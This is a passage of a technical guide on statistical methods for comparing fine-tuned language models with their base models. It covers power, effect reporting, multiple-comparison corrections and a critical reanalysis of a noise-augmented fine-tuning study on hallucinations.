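When the effect comes from a pilot study, the evaluator should subtract the degrees of freedom from W before dividing by the number of scores per model, because chance alone contributes about that much to W. If a pilot with 50 scores per model gives a W of 8 with four degrees of freedom, dividing 8 by 50 suggests that 75 scores per model would be enough. Subtracting 4 first halves the effect and doubles the required number to about 150, though this is still a rough guess because the pilot is so small.

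These are numbers of independent scores. With five runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.6 between runs, 44 independent scores correspond to about 150 actual scores, or 30 prompts, if each model has its own prompts. The formula relies on the large-sample approximation, so simulation is safer for small studies. A correction for multiple comparisons raises the required number further.

Even with 80% power, repeating a study will often give a different result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such studies of a real effect will both be significant only 64% of the time, and that exactly one will be significant 32% of the time. They also warn against calculating power from the observed result. Power calculated this way only restates the p-value, so it can't help explain why the test failed to reject.

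### What to report beside W

A reader needs enough information to judge the size and direction of the change. For the example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and assuming independent scores, an evaluator could report:

- **Samples:** 200 scores per model, one per prompt
- **Test:** W = 43.9, two degrees of freedom, p < 0.001
- **Distributions:** 50 zeros, 100 ones and 50 twos for the base model; 80, 40 and 80 for the fine-tuned model
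- **Change in mean:** 0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.16
- **Change in the share of zeros:** up 15 percentage points, from 25% to 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 24 points
- **Wasserstein distance:** 0.30 points on the scale from 0 to 2

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 15% of the scores would move from 1 to 0 and another 15% from 1 to 2, for an average of 0.30 points. The distance is almost never exactly zero, even between two samples from the same model. Two batches of 200 scores from this base model would differ by about 0.07 on average, which gives a baseline for judging the 0.30.

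If the scores include repeated runs, or if both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should calculate the intervals from prompt-level results. People misread intervals too. According to Lytsy and colleagues, when researchers in the Netherlands gave 562 students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, only about 2% recognised that all six were false. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but this doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

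### Is the choice of distance arbitrary?

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to using distances to compare a model's survey answers with people's. There are many distances to choose from, and they have different flaws. Kullback-Leibler divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped. The Wasserstein distance requires a meaningful distance between answers such as A and C. Without a baseline, it is also unclear whether an intermediate value is large.

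They propose permutation tests instead. They compared GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to answer as a member of various demographic groups, with real respondents on 498 contentious questions, and rejected equality on at least 75% of the questions for every group.

A permutation test solves part of the baseline problem because it shows how large a value chance would produce. But someone still has to choose a statistic, and Hong and colleagues use two, one based on Pearson's chi-squared and the other on Kolmogorov-Smirnov. The share of questions on which they reject the null hypothesis also depends on how many answers they collected per question. With enough answers, a trivial mismatch would count the same as a severe one, so the test can't replace a measure of how large the mismatch is.

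The objection to the Wasserstein distance is strongest for unordered categories, where differences in each category's share are a better measure. Judge ratings are ordered, so a drop from 80 to 40 is worse than a drop from 80 to 75, but a 10-point drop may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

The choice of distance can still change the conclusion. Suppose a base model scores 85 on every answer. One fine-tuned model scores 82 on every answer, and another scores 85 on 97% of its answers and 22 on the other 3%. The Wasserstein distance from the base model is 3 points for the first and 1.9 for the second, so the first seems to have changed more. A version that squares each move before averaging, then takes the square root, reverses the order, giving 3 and 10.9. Someone worried about rare, very bad answers has good reason to prefer the squared version or to report the share of answers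 below 50.

The evaluator should therefore choose the distance before seeing the results, based on which changes would matter in use. Publishing the number of answers at each score lets readers who disagree with the choice calculate a different distance.

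## Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 fine-tuned models with their base models at the 5% level, and none of the 20 has changed. Each test has a 95% chance of not rejecting the null hypothesis, so if the tests are independent, the chance that none rejects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The evaluator therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one false rejection, and the average number of false rejections is one.

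Dependence between the tests changes this probability. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that with m tests at level α, it can be anywhere from α to mα. For 20 tests at the 5% level, it would be 5% if the tests always rejected together and 100% if no two ever rejected together.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family, which is a set of tests that the evaluator corrects together. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict alternative, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. This share is counted as zero when there are no rejections.

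Suppose a study with many tests is repeated ten times, with ten rejections each time. In nine repetitions all the rejections are correct, and in the tenth two are false. One repetition in ten contains a false rejection, so the family-wise error rate is about 10%, but the average share of false rejections is only 2%.

The definition of the false discovery rate has to count V/R as zero when nothing is rejected. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so V/R is 1 whenever there is a rejection. An average over only the studies with rejections would then be 1, and no procedure could keep it below 5%. When every null hypothesis is true, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is the same or lower, so procedures that control only the false discovery rate can have more power.

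### Four procedures, one list of p-values

Suppose an evaluator tests eight fine-tuned variants of one base model and gets p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030, 0.047 and 0.62. Without correction, the first seven are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni procedure divides the error level by the number of tests. With eight tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and only two p-values are below it. The probability of at least one false rejection can't exceed the sum of each test's probability of a false rejection, which is at most 8 × 0.00625, or 5%.

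Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a version with more power:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject the null hypotheses for all the smaller ones.

Here the third p-value, 0.008, is just below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The fourth, 0.012, is above 0.05/5, or 0.010, so Holm's procedure rejects three.

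The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values and rank them, with 1 for the smallest.
2. Give each p-value a threshold of 0.05 × rank/8.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. Reject its null hypothesis and those for all the smaller p-values.

This procedure rejects six null hypotheses because the sixth p-value, 0.030, is below its threshold of 0.0375, while the seventh, 0.047, is above its threshold of 0.044. It rejects all six even if some of the smaller p-values are above their own thresholds.

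In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that a stricter version controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It divides the error level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m before applying the same steps. With eight tests the sum is 2.72, so the error level falls from 5% to 1.84%. This version rejects two hypotheses here, the same number as Bonferroni.

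Adjusting the p-values is often easier than adjusting the thresholds. The evaluator rejects a null hypothesis when its adjusted p-value is at or below the chosen error level. *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* describes this approach for several procedures. For Holm, the evaluator multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next by 7, and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match that one. For Benjamini-Hochberg, the evaluator multiplies each p-value by 8 and divides by its rank, then lowers any result that is higher than a later one to match the smallest later result.

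| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |
| 0.003 | 0.0071 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |
| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.048 | 0.0188 | 0.021 |
| 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.060 | 0.0250 | 0.024 |
| 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.084 | 0.0313 | 0.034 |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.090 | 0.0375 | 0.040 |
| 0.047 | 0.0250 | 0.094 | 0.0438 | 0.054 |
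| 0.62 | 0.0500 | 0.62 | 0.0500 | 0.62 |

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by 8, so 0.62 becomes 4.96. Programs normally report this as 1, but *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) deliberately leaves such values uncapped in a table of ten tests, where the largest is 9.08. The uncapped 4.96 is the number of p-values of 0.62 or less that the evaluator should expect if every null hypothesis were true.

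### Why Holm's procedure works

Holm's procedure can reject more null hypotheses than Bonferroni's, with the same guarantee on the error rate. Suppose five of the eight variants have not changed. Before its first false rejection, the procedure can have rejected at most the three false null hypotheses. At least five tests are then left, so the threshold is at most 0.05/5, or 0.01. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the five unchanged variants to have a p-value of 0.01 or less, which has a probability of at most 5 × 0.01, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of unchanged variants and doesn't assume that the tests are independent. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) generalises the argument, showing how to turn other one-step corrections into stepwise ones.

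Holm concluded that his stepwise procedure should replace Bonferroni wherever people use it. In one of his examples, with ten tests at the 5% level, four of the effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and the stepwise procedure 57%. Bonferroni keeps one advantage because it also gives confidence intervals, which Holm's procedure can't make narrower.

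Either way, correction reduces power. With four degrees of freedom, the Epps-Singleton statistic W must exceed about 14.4 instead of 9.5 for the smallest of eight p-values to be significant. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 50% more scores.

None of these procedures can correct invalid p-values. In the earlier example, the evaluator treats five correlated runs per prompt as independent, which makes W about 3.4 times too large. A test of two identical models then rejects the null hypothesis about 38% of the time, even at the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests. With eight such independent tests, at least one false rejection is almost certain.

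### Both corrections on the same data

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to explain why people of different nationalities, races and religions had succeeded or failed. They measured how strongly each model preferred internal causes (effort or ability) to external ones (luck or task difficulty). They tested whether this preference differed from zero for each combination of identity, gender, scenario and outcome. They base their claims mainly on the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and report the Holm correction as a stricter check.

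Of 2,940 tests, 2,412 were significant without correction, 2,391 after Benjamini-Hochberg and 2,015 after Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg changed so little because its threshold rises with the share of null hypotheses rejected, and most were rejected here. In the 600 nationality tests for one model, Aya-Expanse-8B, it rejected 472, so its threshold was 472/600 of 5%, or 3.9%. Holm's procedure stopped after 372 rejections, when its threshold was 5% divided by the 228 remaining tests, or about 0.02%.

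Neither correction makes these counts good evidence of bias between groups. The null hypothesis was that a model has no preference between internal and external causes. If a model credited everyone's success to effort, the test would reject this hypothesis for every nationality, even if the model treated them all alike. Showing bias requires comparing the groups directly.

### Which claims need a correction

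Whether to correct depends on how the test results support the claim. The claim "at least one variant changed" needs a correction because a single significant result would be enough to support it. With eight independent tests and no real changes, an evaluator who didn't correct would make this claim 34% of the time. In the example, the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.0032, so the claim is well supported. To name the variants that changed, an evaluator can use Holm's procedure, which identifies three in the example.

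Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when one mistake is likely to make the whole conclusion wrong. Their example is comparing several new treatments with a standard one, then choosing a single treatment from those that test significantly better. Choosing one fine-tuned model to release because it seems to have improved is similar.

In a broad screen of many metrics, the evaluator will investigate the rejections further and can tolerate a few false leads, so the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that screening studies may even use a higher level than the usual 5%. An evaluator with little time for follow-up needs a lower level.

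In the earlier example of an auditor who checks 100 hosted models, 10 of them altered, uncorrected tests detect 8 of the altered models, but 36% of the rejections are wrong. Benjamini-Hochberg would reduce the average share of wrong rejections to about 5%. However, if the tests are ordinary comparisons of two averages, it would detect only about 4 of the altered models, and Bonferroni would detect 2 or 3. The auditor could recover the lost power by collecting more answers.

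Whether a study's main finding is significant can depend on which error rate is controlled. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments. The original analysis had found lower mortality with one of them (p = 0.0095), without correcting for multiple comparisons. This was the fourth smallest of 15 p-values. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0033 for a family-wise error rate of 5%, so the difference in mortality isn't significant under that correction. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%, because the threshold for the fourth smallest p-value is 0.0133.

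An evaluator who fixes one main test in advance, and bases the conclusion on it alone, doesn't need to correct it for secondary tests. A whole set of planned tests still needs correction, because twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false rejection even if the evaluator planned them all. Many textbooks recommend leaving planned tests uncorrected, but Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, finds no scientific basis for this advice.

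A claim that requires every test to reject, such as "all eight variants changed", needs no correction. If even one variant is unchanged, the evaluator makes this false claim only if that variant's test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the power to support such a claim can be low. If all eight variants have changed and each independent test has 80% power, all eight tests reject only 17% of the time. In the example, the evaluator can't make the claim because one p-value is 0.62.

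### The case against routine correction

Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that reducing false rejections makes researchers miss more real effects. He also objected that correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything observed. In his view, this contradicts the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws.

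In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), Perneger also objected that correction makes the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In the list of eight, the variant with a p-value of 0.012 isn't significant after Holm's correction. If the evaluator had tested only that variant and three of the four with larger p-values, it would be significant with the same scores, because the threshold for the smallest of four p-values is 0.0125. Perneger recommends describing which tests were done, and why, instead of adjusting the p-values.

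Frane replies that both authors are wrong about the universal null hypothesis. Bonferroni and similar procedures limit false rejections however many of the null hypotheses are true, so they support conclusions about individual tests. Even if only two are true, testing both without correction nearly doubles the chance of a false rejection. Frane argues that the remedy for missed effects is a larger sample. This argument is stronger for language models than for medicine, because an evaluator can usually generate more answers easily, whereas a clinical trial must recruit more patients.

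Rothman's doubt about the null hypothesis applies well to fine-tuning, which almost always changes the scores a little. But correction is useful even if no null hypothesis is exactly true. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the pass rate of each of 20 models from 60% to 59%, and the evaluator has 200 answers from each model and its base. There is about a 68% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests rejects the null hypothesis. With this many answers, only a gap of nearly 10 points is significant, so any significant result exaggerates the size of the change about tenfold or more. More than a quarter of significant results would show a rise instead of a fall.

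In the more recent *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), Rubin argues that only claims resting on "at least one" significant result need an adjustment. If a researcher tests 20 hypotheses and draws a separate conclusion about each, each hypothesis has only one chance to be wrongly rejected, so its error rate stays at 5%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) extends this argument to tests that the researcher ran but didn't report.

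Rubin is right about the error rate of each separate test. If an evaluator repeatedly compares the honesty scores of two identical models, 5% of the comparisons will be significant, however many other metrics the evaluator tests. But readers rarely see a random selection of metrics. An evaluator who tests 20 metrics on identical models and writes about whichever is significant will have a false result to report 64% of the time, and this is the rate that matters to someone reading only the headline. Publishing every result would let readers judge for themselves, as Perneger suggests. The evaluator can do this and also report adjusted p-values beside the unadjusted ones.

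### Which tests belong in the family

Frane argues that the choice of family is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size or error level. Critics of correction often call it arbitrary, since a family could include every test in a researcher's career. A sensible starting point is to include every test that could have led to the same claim. If eight variants each have scores for honesty, refusals and three other behaviours, there are 40 tests. An evaluator who will draw separate conclusions about each behaviour could use five families of eight. An evaluator who will announce that "fine-tuning changed behaviour" if any of the 40 tests is significant needs a single family.

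How the tests are grouped can greatly change the number of significant results. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a disputed study of children exposed to low levels of lead, with 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of language and reaction time. A correction for the family-wise error rate gives six significant results when applied to each group separately, but only two when applied to all 35 outcomes together. Benjamini-Hochberg gives nine either way. Corrections for the false discovery rate are often less sensitive to grouping because their threshold depends on the proportion of tests that reject the null hypothesis.

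The same property makes Benjamini-Hochberg easier to manipulate. Suppose the evaluator adds 12 comparisons that are certain to be significant, such as whether a model fine-tuned to answer in French now writes more French. In the combined family of 20, the p-value of 0.047 ranks 19th and becomes significant because its threshold rises to 0.0475. Holm's procedure would reject the 12 added null hypotheses first and then treat the original eight exactly as before. An evaluator who uses Benjamini-Hochberg should keep checks with obvious answers out of the family.

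*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of how to report families of tests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models to prefer either logical or personal considerations, then compared the variants with their base models and with each other. For each family, they give the number of tests and both the raw and the Holm-adjusted p-values. In a family of 36 tests on how the models label text, the correction raises one p-value from 0.031 to 0.0625, so that test is no longer significant, but 34 of the other 35 still are. In a family of 72 tests on performance, a p-value of 0.019 becomes 0.23. Holm multiplies it by only 12 because 60 tests have smaller p-values. Liu and colleagues also put additional checks in separate families, with a rule that these can't replace a failed main result. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory because they planned it after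 collecting the outputs.

Garg and colleagues applied Holm's correction within each of their sets of 24 tests. The correction needs only the p-values, so readers can also apply it to published results, such as the 29 p-values in the 2025 study of noise-augmented fine-tuning.

### Tries that nobody reports

Tests left out of the report still count toward the number of comparisons. Suppose an evaluator tries three scores, four checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and two sets of t values for the Epps-Singleton test, and reports the combination with the smallest p-value. If these 24 tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 71%. They reuse much of the same data, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Trying different prompt sets or judge instructions also raises the chance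 of a false rejection.

Rubin's argument could justify treating the reported test separately, but only for a claim about that one score at that one checkpoint. If the evaluator would have written "fine-tuning changed honesty" after a significant result from any of the 24 tests, the claim requires only one rejection, so all 24 tests belong in the family.

An evaluator can correct for multiple comparisons only if they know how many there were. Frane warns that when the tests weren't planned, nobody knows how many the researcher might have chosen from, and correcting only for those actually run gives a false sense of security. For example, an evaluator may look at the two histograms and then test the score where they seem to differ most. They run only one formal test, but they have informally compared every score. The safest remedy, as in Kaplan's study, is to run the chosen analysis once on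 new answers.

### One base sample for every variant

Evaluators usually collect one set of base scores and compare every variant with it. This saves money, but it makes the tests dependent. If the base model's answers happen to score unusually high, every variant will look worse by comparison.

For averages or pass rates, the correlation between two variants' differences from the base is n/(n + n₀), where n is the number of scores per variant and n₀ is the number from the base. This assumes that all the models have equally variable scores and that each variant answers its own prompts. The correlation is 0.5 when n and n₀ are equal.

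Suppose an evaluator compares the pass rates of 20 unchanged variants with that of one shared base sample, using samples of equal size and testing at the 5% level without correction. The average number of false rejections is still one, as it would be with a separate base sample for each variant. Sharing the base sample lowers the chance of at least one false rejection from 64% to about 42%, but raises the chance of five or more from about 0.3% to about 5%. Five significant variants may not be five separate pieces of evidence, because a single unrepresentative base sample could have produced them all.

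Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli remain valid because their guarantees hold under any dependence between the tests. The original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a larger statistic for an unchanged variant must not make large statistics for the other variants less likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that one-sided comparisons of several treatments with a single control meet this condition when the data are normally distributed, but they left open how far the result extends to two-sided tests. Their proof doesn't cover the Epps-Singleton test, which is effectively two-sided because W is large whichever way the scores move.

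This gap may not matter much in practice. With eight unchanged variants, the false discovery rate of Benjamini-Hochberg could be as high as 2.72 × 5%, or about 14%, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call the kind of dependence that produces this "quite bizarre". A bigger concern is that the false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies. With a shared base sample, most studies may have no false rejections and a few may have many, and the evaluator can't tell which kind they have run. Holm is safer if the evaluator wants to claim that particular variants changed.

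A larger base sample helps with both problems. With 200 scores per variant and 800 from the base, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The variance of each difference also falls by more than a third, so the tests gain power.

The evaluator can also check the significant variants against a fresh base sample. If the first base sample was unrepresentative, most of the differences should shrink or disappear. It is better to collect new answers from those variants too, because the evaluator selected them partly because their own scores were extreme. If all the answers are new, the follow-up tests need correcting only for the number of variants retested.

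A joint permutation test builds the shared base sample into the calculation:

1. Compute W for each variant against the base.
2. Pool the scores from the base and all the variants, and reshuffle which model each score belongs to.
3. Recompute W for every variant and record only the largest value.
4. Repeat the last two steps 9,999 times. A variant's adjusted p-value is the share of all 10,000 largest values, including the real one, that are at least as large as its own W.

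Every reshuffle compares all the variants with one base sample, so an unlucky base sample raises many values of W together, as it does in the original data. If the models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should reshuffle the labels within each prompt and keep repeated runs together. If the tests have different degrees of freedom, the evaluator should use the smallest p-value instead of the largest W.

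This version reliably shows only that at least one variant changed. If some variants have changed, their scores also enter the pool and can distort the comparison for the others. To identify a particular variant as changed, the evaluator can run the test on every group of variants that includes it, reshuffling only the scores of that group and the base, and require every test to be significant. With eight variants, each belongs to 128 groups, which a computer can feasibly test.

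The joint test also avoids a limit of separate permutation tests, whose p-values can't be smaller than one divided by the number of arrangements tried. With 999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so Bonferroni at the 0.05 level can't reject any hypothesis in a family of more than 50 tests. Liu and colleagues used 99,999 reshuffles for most of their tests, which allows p-values as low as 0.00001. The largest-W method gives an adjusted p-value directly, so 9,999 reshuffles are enough for any number of variants.

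Methods that allow for a shared control often gain little power over Holm's procedure. Holm compared his procedure with one designed for a shared control, for nine treatments with four observations per group. The largest t statistic had to exceed 2.54 with the specialised procedure and 2.71 with Holm's. In an experiment that Benjamini and Yekutieli cite, six groups of mice received different solutions and shared one control group. A stepwise resampling method that allowed for the shared control found three significant differences at the 5% level, and applying Holm's procedure to the same six p-values also gives three.

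## A published case: fine-tuning with noise to reduce hallucinations

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* uses most of the methods described so far. The paper, by Afshin Khadangi and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, introduces NoiseFiT, a training method meant to make language models hallucinate less, that is, state fewer falsehoods. It then applies the Epps-Singleton test to the results and corrects the p-values with Holm's procedure. Khadangi and colleagues posted the paper in April 2025, and the figures below come from the last revision, dated 3 May 2025.

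### How NoiseFiT trains a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers (activations) into another. NoiseFiT adds random noise to the activations of some layers during fine-tuning:

1. Run a batch of training text through the model normally, then again with noise.
2. For each layer, divide the average size of the normal activations by the average change the noise caused. This is the layer's signal-to-noise ratio.
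3. Choose a fixed number of layers, often three, with either the highest or the lowest ratios.
4. Train with noise in those layers. The noise grows when the model is less certain about the next token, and a base setting, between 0.001 and 0.3 in the experiments, scales it up or down.

NoiseFiT also changes the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token of the training text. NoiseFiT adds a penalty when the noisy predictions differ from the noise-free ones, and another when two noisy passes produce different predictions.

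### The experiment

Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned five small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 832 short questions and answers, such as who discovered the electron. They then tested the models on 208 new questions in 17 categories, including capitals, currencies, inventions and paintings. Each model answered every question five times, and xAI's Grok 3 judged the answers.

For each of five models, the paper compares the base model, an ordinary fine-tune (called BaseFiT, trained on the same data without the noise) and several noisy variants. Mistral-7B had 13 noisy variants and the other models had four each. The *Supplementary* page on NoiseFiT's project website gives a total of 39 configurations, which matches 29 noisy variants, five ordinary fine-tunes and five base models. The page also mentions eight standard benchmarks, while the paper has six, so it may describe a later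 stage of the work.

The overall scores below are percentages, and higher is better:

| Model | Base | Ordinary fine-tune | Noisy variants, range | Noisy variants, average | Variants above ordinary fine-tune | W against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 to 55.8 | 54.3 | 2 of 4 | 52.6 to 94.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 to 70.2 | 68.0 | 3 of 4 | 46.3 to 62.6 |
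| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 30.2 to 36.6 | 33.2 | 4 of 4 | 11.7 to 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 43.8 to 54.6 | 50.7 | 3 of 4 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 77.2 | 74.4 to 78.4 | 76.2 | 3 of 13 | 49.9 to 86.0 |

The last column gives the Epps-Singleton statistic W, calculated with SciPy, comparing each noisy variant with its base model. After correction, 28 of the 29 tests reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

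### Redoing the correction

The number of rejections differs between the paper's text and its tables. The text describes the "Significant" column as "uniformly True", with adjusted p-values up to 0.018. But one variant in the Gemma table is marked as not significant (W = 7.663, p = 0.105), and the highest adjusted p-value among the rejections is 0.019, for a Qwen variant. The next sentence of the text correctly refers to significant results in "nearly all" experiments.

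The earlier formula for four degrees of freedom reproduces the p-values, giving 0.0194 for the Qwen variant (W = 11.742) and 0.105 for the Gemma variant. It also gives the unrounded p-values that Holm's procedure needs.

Holm's procedure multiplies smaller p-values by larger factors. Khadangi and colleagues applied it separately to each model's variants, as we can see from the four Qwen p-values. The largest stays at 0.019, and the next largest doubles from 0.00076 to 0.0015, which the table rounds to 0.002.

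All 29 tests belong in one family because the paper's conclusion is about noisy fine-tuning in general and draws on all five models. Separate corrections would suit separate claims about each model. The weakest rejection has a p-value of 0.0194, and only the Gemma result has a larger one, so Holm's procedure multiplies 0.0194 by two. The result, 0.039, is below 0.05, and all 28 rejections remain. The Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0194 by 29, giving 0.56, and leave 27 rejections.

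The family of tests may be incomplete. The paper's benchmark results include 20 noisy variants of Mistral, seven more than the hallucination results. If those seven were also tested for hallucinations, the tests belong in the family, and even one p-value above 0.0194 among them would raise the Qwen variant's adjusted p-value to 0.058. Such a p-value is unlikely, since every published W for Mistral is close to 50 or higher.

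Because the variants of each model share one set of base scores, the 28 rejections are not independent. The W values are too large to be plausibly explained by an unlucky base sample, but a problem with how a base model answered would affect every comparison with it.

### What counted as one score

The paper doesn't state the unit of analysis, but the test's four degrees of freedom rule out the possibility that the evaluators entered a right/wrong mark for each answer. Four degrees of freedom require at least five distinct scores. With right/wrong marks, there would have been one degree of freedom, and the Qwen variant's p-value would have been about 0.0006 instead of 0.019.

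Two reports on the project website narrow this down further. NoiseFiT's *Llama 3.2 1B 0.01 L*, which covers one noisy variant, gives an overall average of 2.77 out of 5 across 208 "prompt responses". The six medical questions average 2.83, for a total of 17, and the 15 currency questions average 3.87, for a total of 58. In the report on another variant, NoiseFiT's *Llama 3.2 1B 0.1 L*, the medical and currency totals are also whole numbers, 16 and 49. If each question's score were an average of five separate ratings, most of these totals would not be whole numbers. Each question therefore probably received a single whole-number score from 0 to 5, most likely the number of its five answers that Grok judged correct.

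If the test used those scores, each sample had 208, one per question, and repeated runs would not inflate W. The two models answered the same questions, but that normally makes the test reject too rarely, so it isn't a reason to doubt the rejections either.

A less favourable possibility is that Grok rated every answer from 0 to 5 and all 1,040 ratings went into the test as if they were independent. With the correlation of 0.6 between runs assumed earlier, W would be about 3.4 times too large. Dividing every W by 3.4 and reapplying Holm's procedure to each model would leave all 21 rejections for the two Llama models and Mistral, but none of the seven for Qwen and Gemma. This calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the opposite effect of shared questions. The main finding, that the scores changed, therefore holds for three of the five models under either reading.

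### Too large for a change in the average

The W values are much larger than the changes in the average scores would suggest. Among the Llama-3.2-1B variants, the best one is 7.2 points above the base. With 208 scores per model, the squared z statistic for that gap is

z² = 7.2² / (2 × SD²/208),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, assumed equal for both models. An SD of 30 gives a z² of 6.0. An SD of 50, about the largest possible, gives 2.2. The paper's category scores set an upper limit. Some categories average above 90 and others below 20, and this spread alone keeps z² below about 10.3. Yet W is above 52 for all four variants.

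If there was one score per question, most of W must come from something other than the difference in average scores. With 1,040 ratings treated as independent, z² would be five times larger, and the difference in averages could account for much more of W. The published tables don't show how many questions received each score, so the explanation below is an inference.

Fine-tuning may have made the models more consistent. A base model that gets a question right in two or three of its five tries scores 2 or 3. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time after fine-tuning, the score moves to 0 or 5. If the share of questions with a score of 0 or 5 rose from 30% to 65%, the squared z statistic for that share alone would be about 58, close to the published values of W, even if the average score didn't change.

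The category scores fit this explanation. From the base Llama-3.2-1B to its best noisy variant, scores rose from 48.4% to 96.6% on questions about the dates of historical events and from 34.6% to 74.6% on questions about currencies, but fell from 74.6% to 29.4% on questions about famous sports players. Weighted by the number of questions, the categories that improved added 14.4 points to the overall score, and those that got worse subtracted 7.2, cancelling half of the gain.

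The models' next-token predictions also provide some evidence. Khadangi and colleagues measured the entropy of these predictions, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when a few are much more likely than the rest. The noisy variants of the Llama models and Mistral typically had lower entropy than their base models, so their repeated answers should have become more alike. The noisy variants of Qwen and Gemma had higher entropy. The three models whose entropy fell also have the largest W values, as we would expect if their answers had become more consistent. However, five models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways.

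A model can become more consistent without hallucinating less. Suppose a model was wrong half the time on every question, and after fine-tuning it is always wrong on half of the questions and always right on the rest. It gives users as many falsehoods as before, but the test would still reject the null hypothesis. Someone with the individual scores could check whether this happened by counting how many questions each model got right zero, one, two, three, four and five times.

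### Did the noise do it?

Khadangi and colleagues conclude from the significant results that noise "acts as a regularizer", meaning that it stops the model from fitting its training data too closely and so helps it answer new questions. The reported tests can't support this conclusion because they compare the noisy variants with the base model, which had neither the noise nor the training on 832 questions and answers. To isolate the effect of the noise, the variants need to be compared with the ordinary fine-tune, which had the same training data.

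With Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary fine-tune also fell sharply on sports players, from 74.6% to 30.6%, and rose on the dates of historical events, from 48.4% to 98.4%. All four noisy variants changed by similar amounts, ending between 26.6% and 32.0% on sports players and between 93.4% and 100% on event dates. These large changes can't be due to the noise. An Epps-Singleton test of the ordinary fine-tune against the base would probably have rejected the null hypothesis too.

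For Mistral, all 13 variants differ significantly from the base model and score higher than its 70.6%. But only three score higher than the ordinary fine-tune's 77.2%, the best of them by 1.2 points. The nine variants with noise in 12 layers or in all layers all score lower than the ordinary fine-tune.

Even the count of three is uncertain. Averaging the category scores, weighted by number of questions, gives most of the overall scores in the paper's tables to within about half a point, but three of the Mistral variants differ by more. The paper reports two of them just above the ordinary fine-tune, at 77.3% and 77.4%, but the weighted average for both is 76.3%. The third has a reported score of 76.5% and a weighted average of 78.2%. By the weighted averages, only two of the 13 variants beat the ordinary fine-tune.

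The Gemma results show that a rejection doesn't imply an improvement. The base model scored 50.6%, and its four variants scored 54.6%, 53.2%, 51.0% and 43.8%. The test table labels the variants only "Noisy1" to "Noisy4", so it is unclear which test result belongs to which variant. But three of the four tests reject, so at least one rejection must belong to either the 51.0% variant, whose average is close to the base's, or the 43.8% variant, which is much worse.

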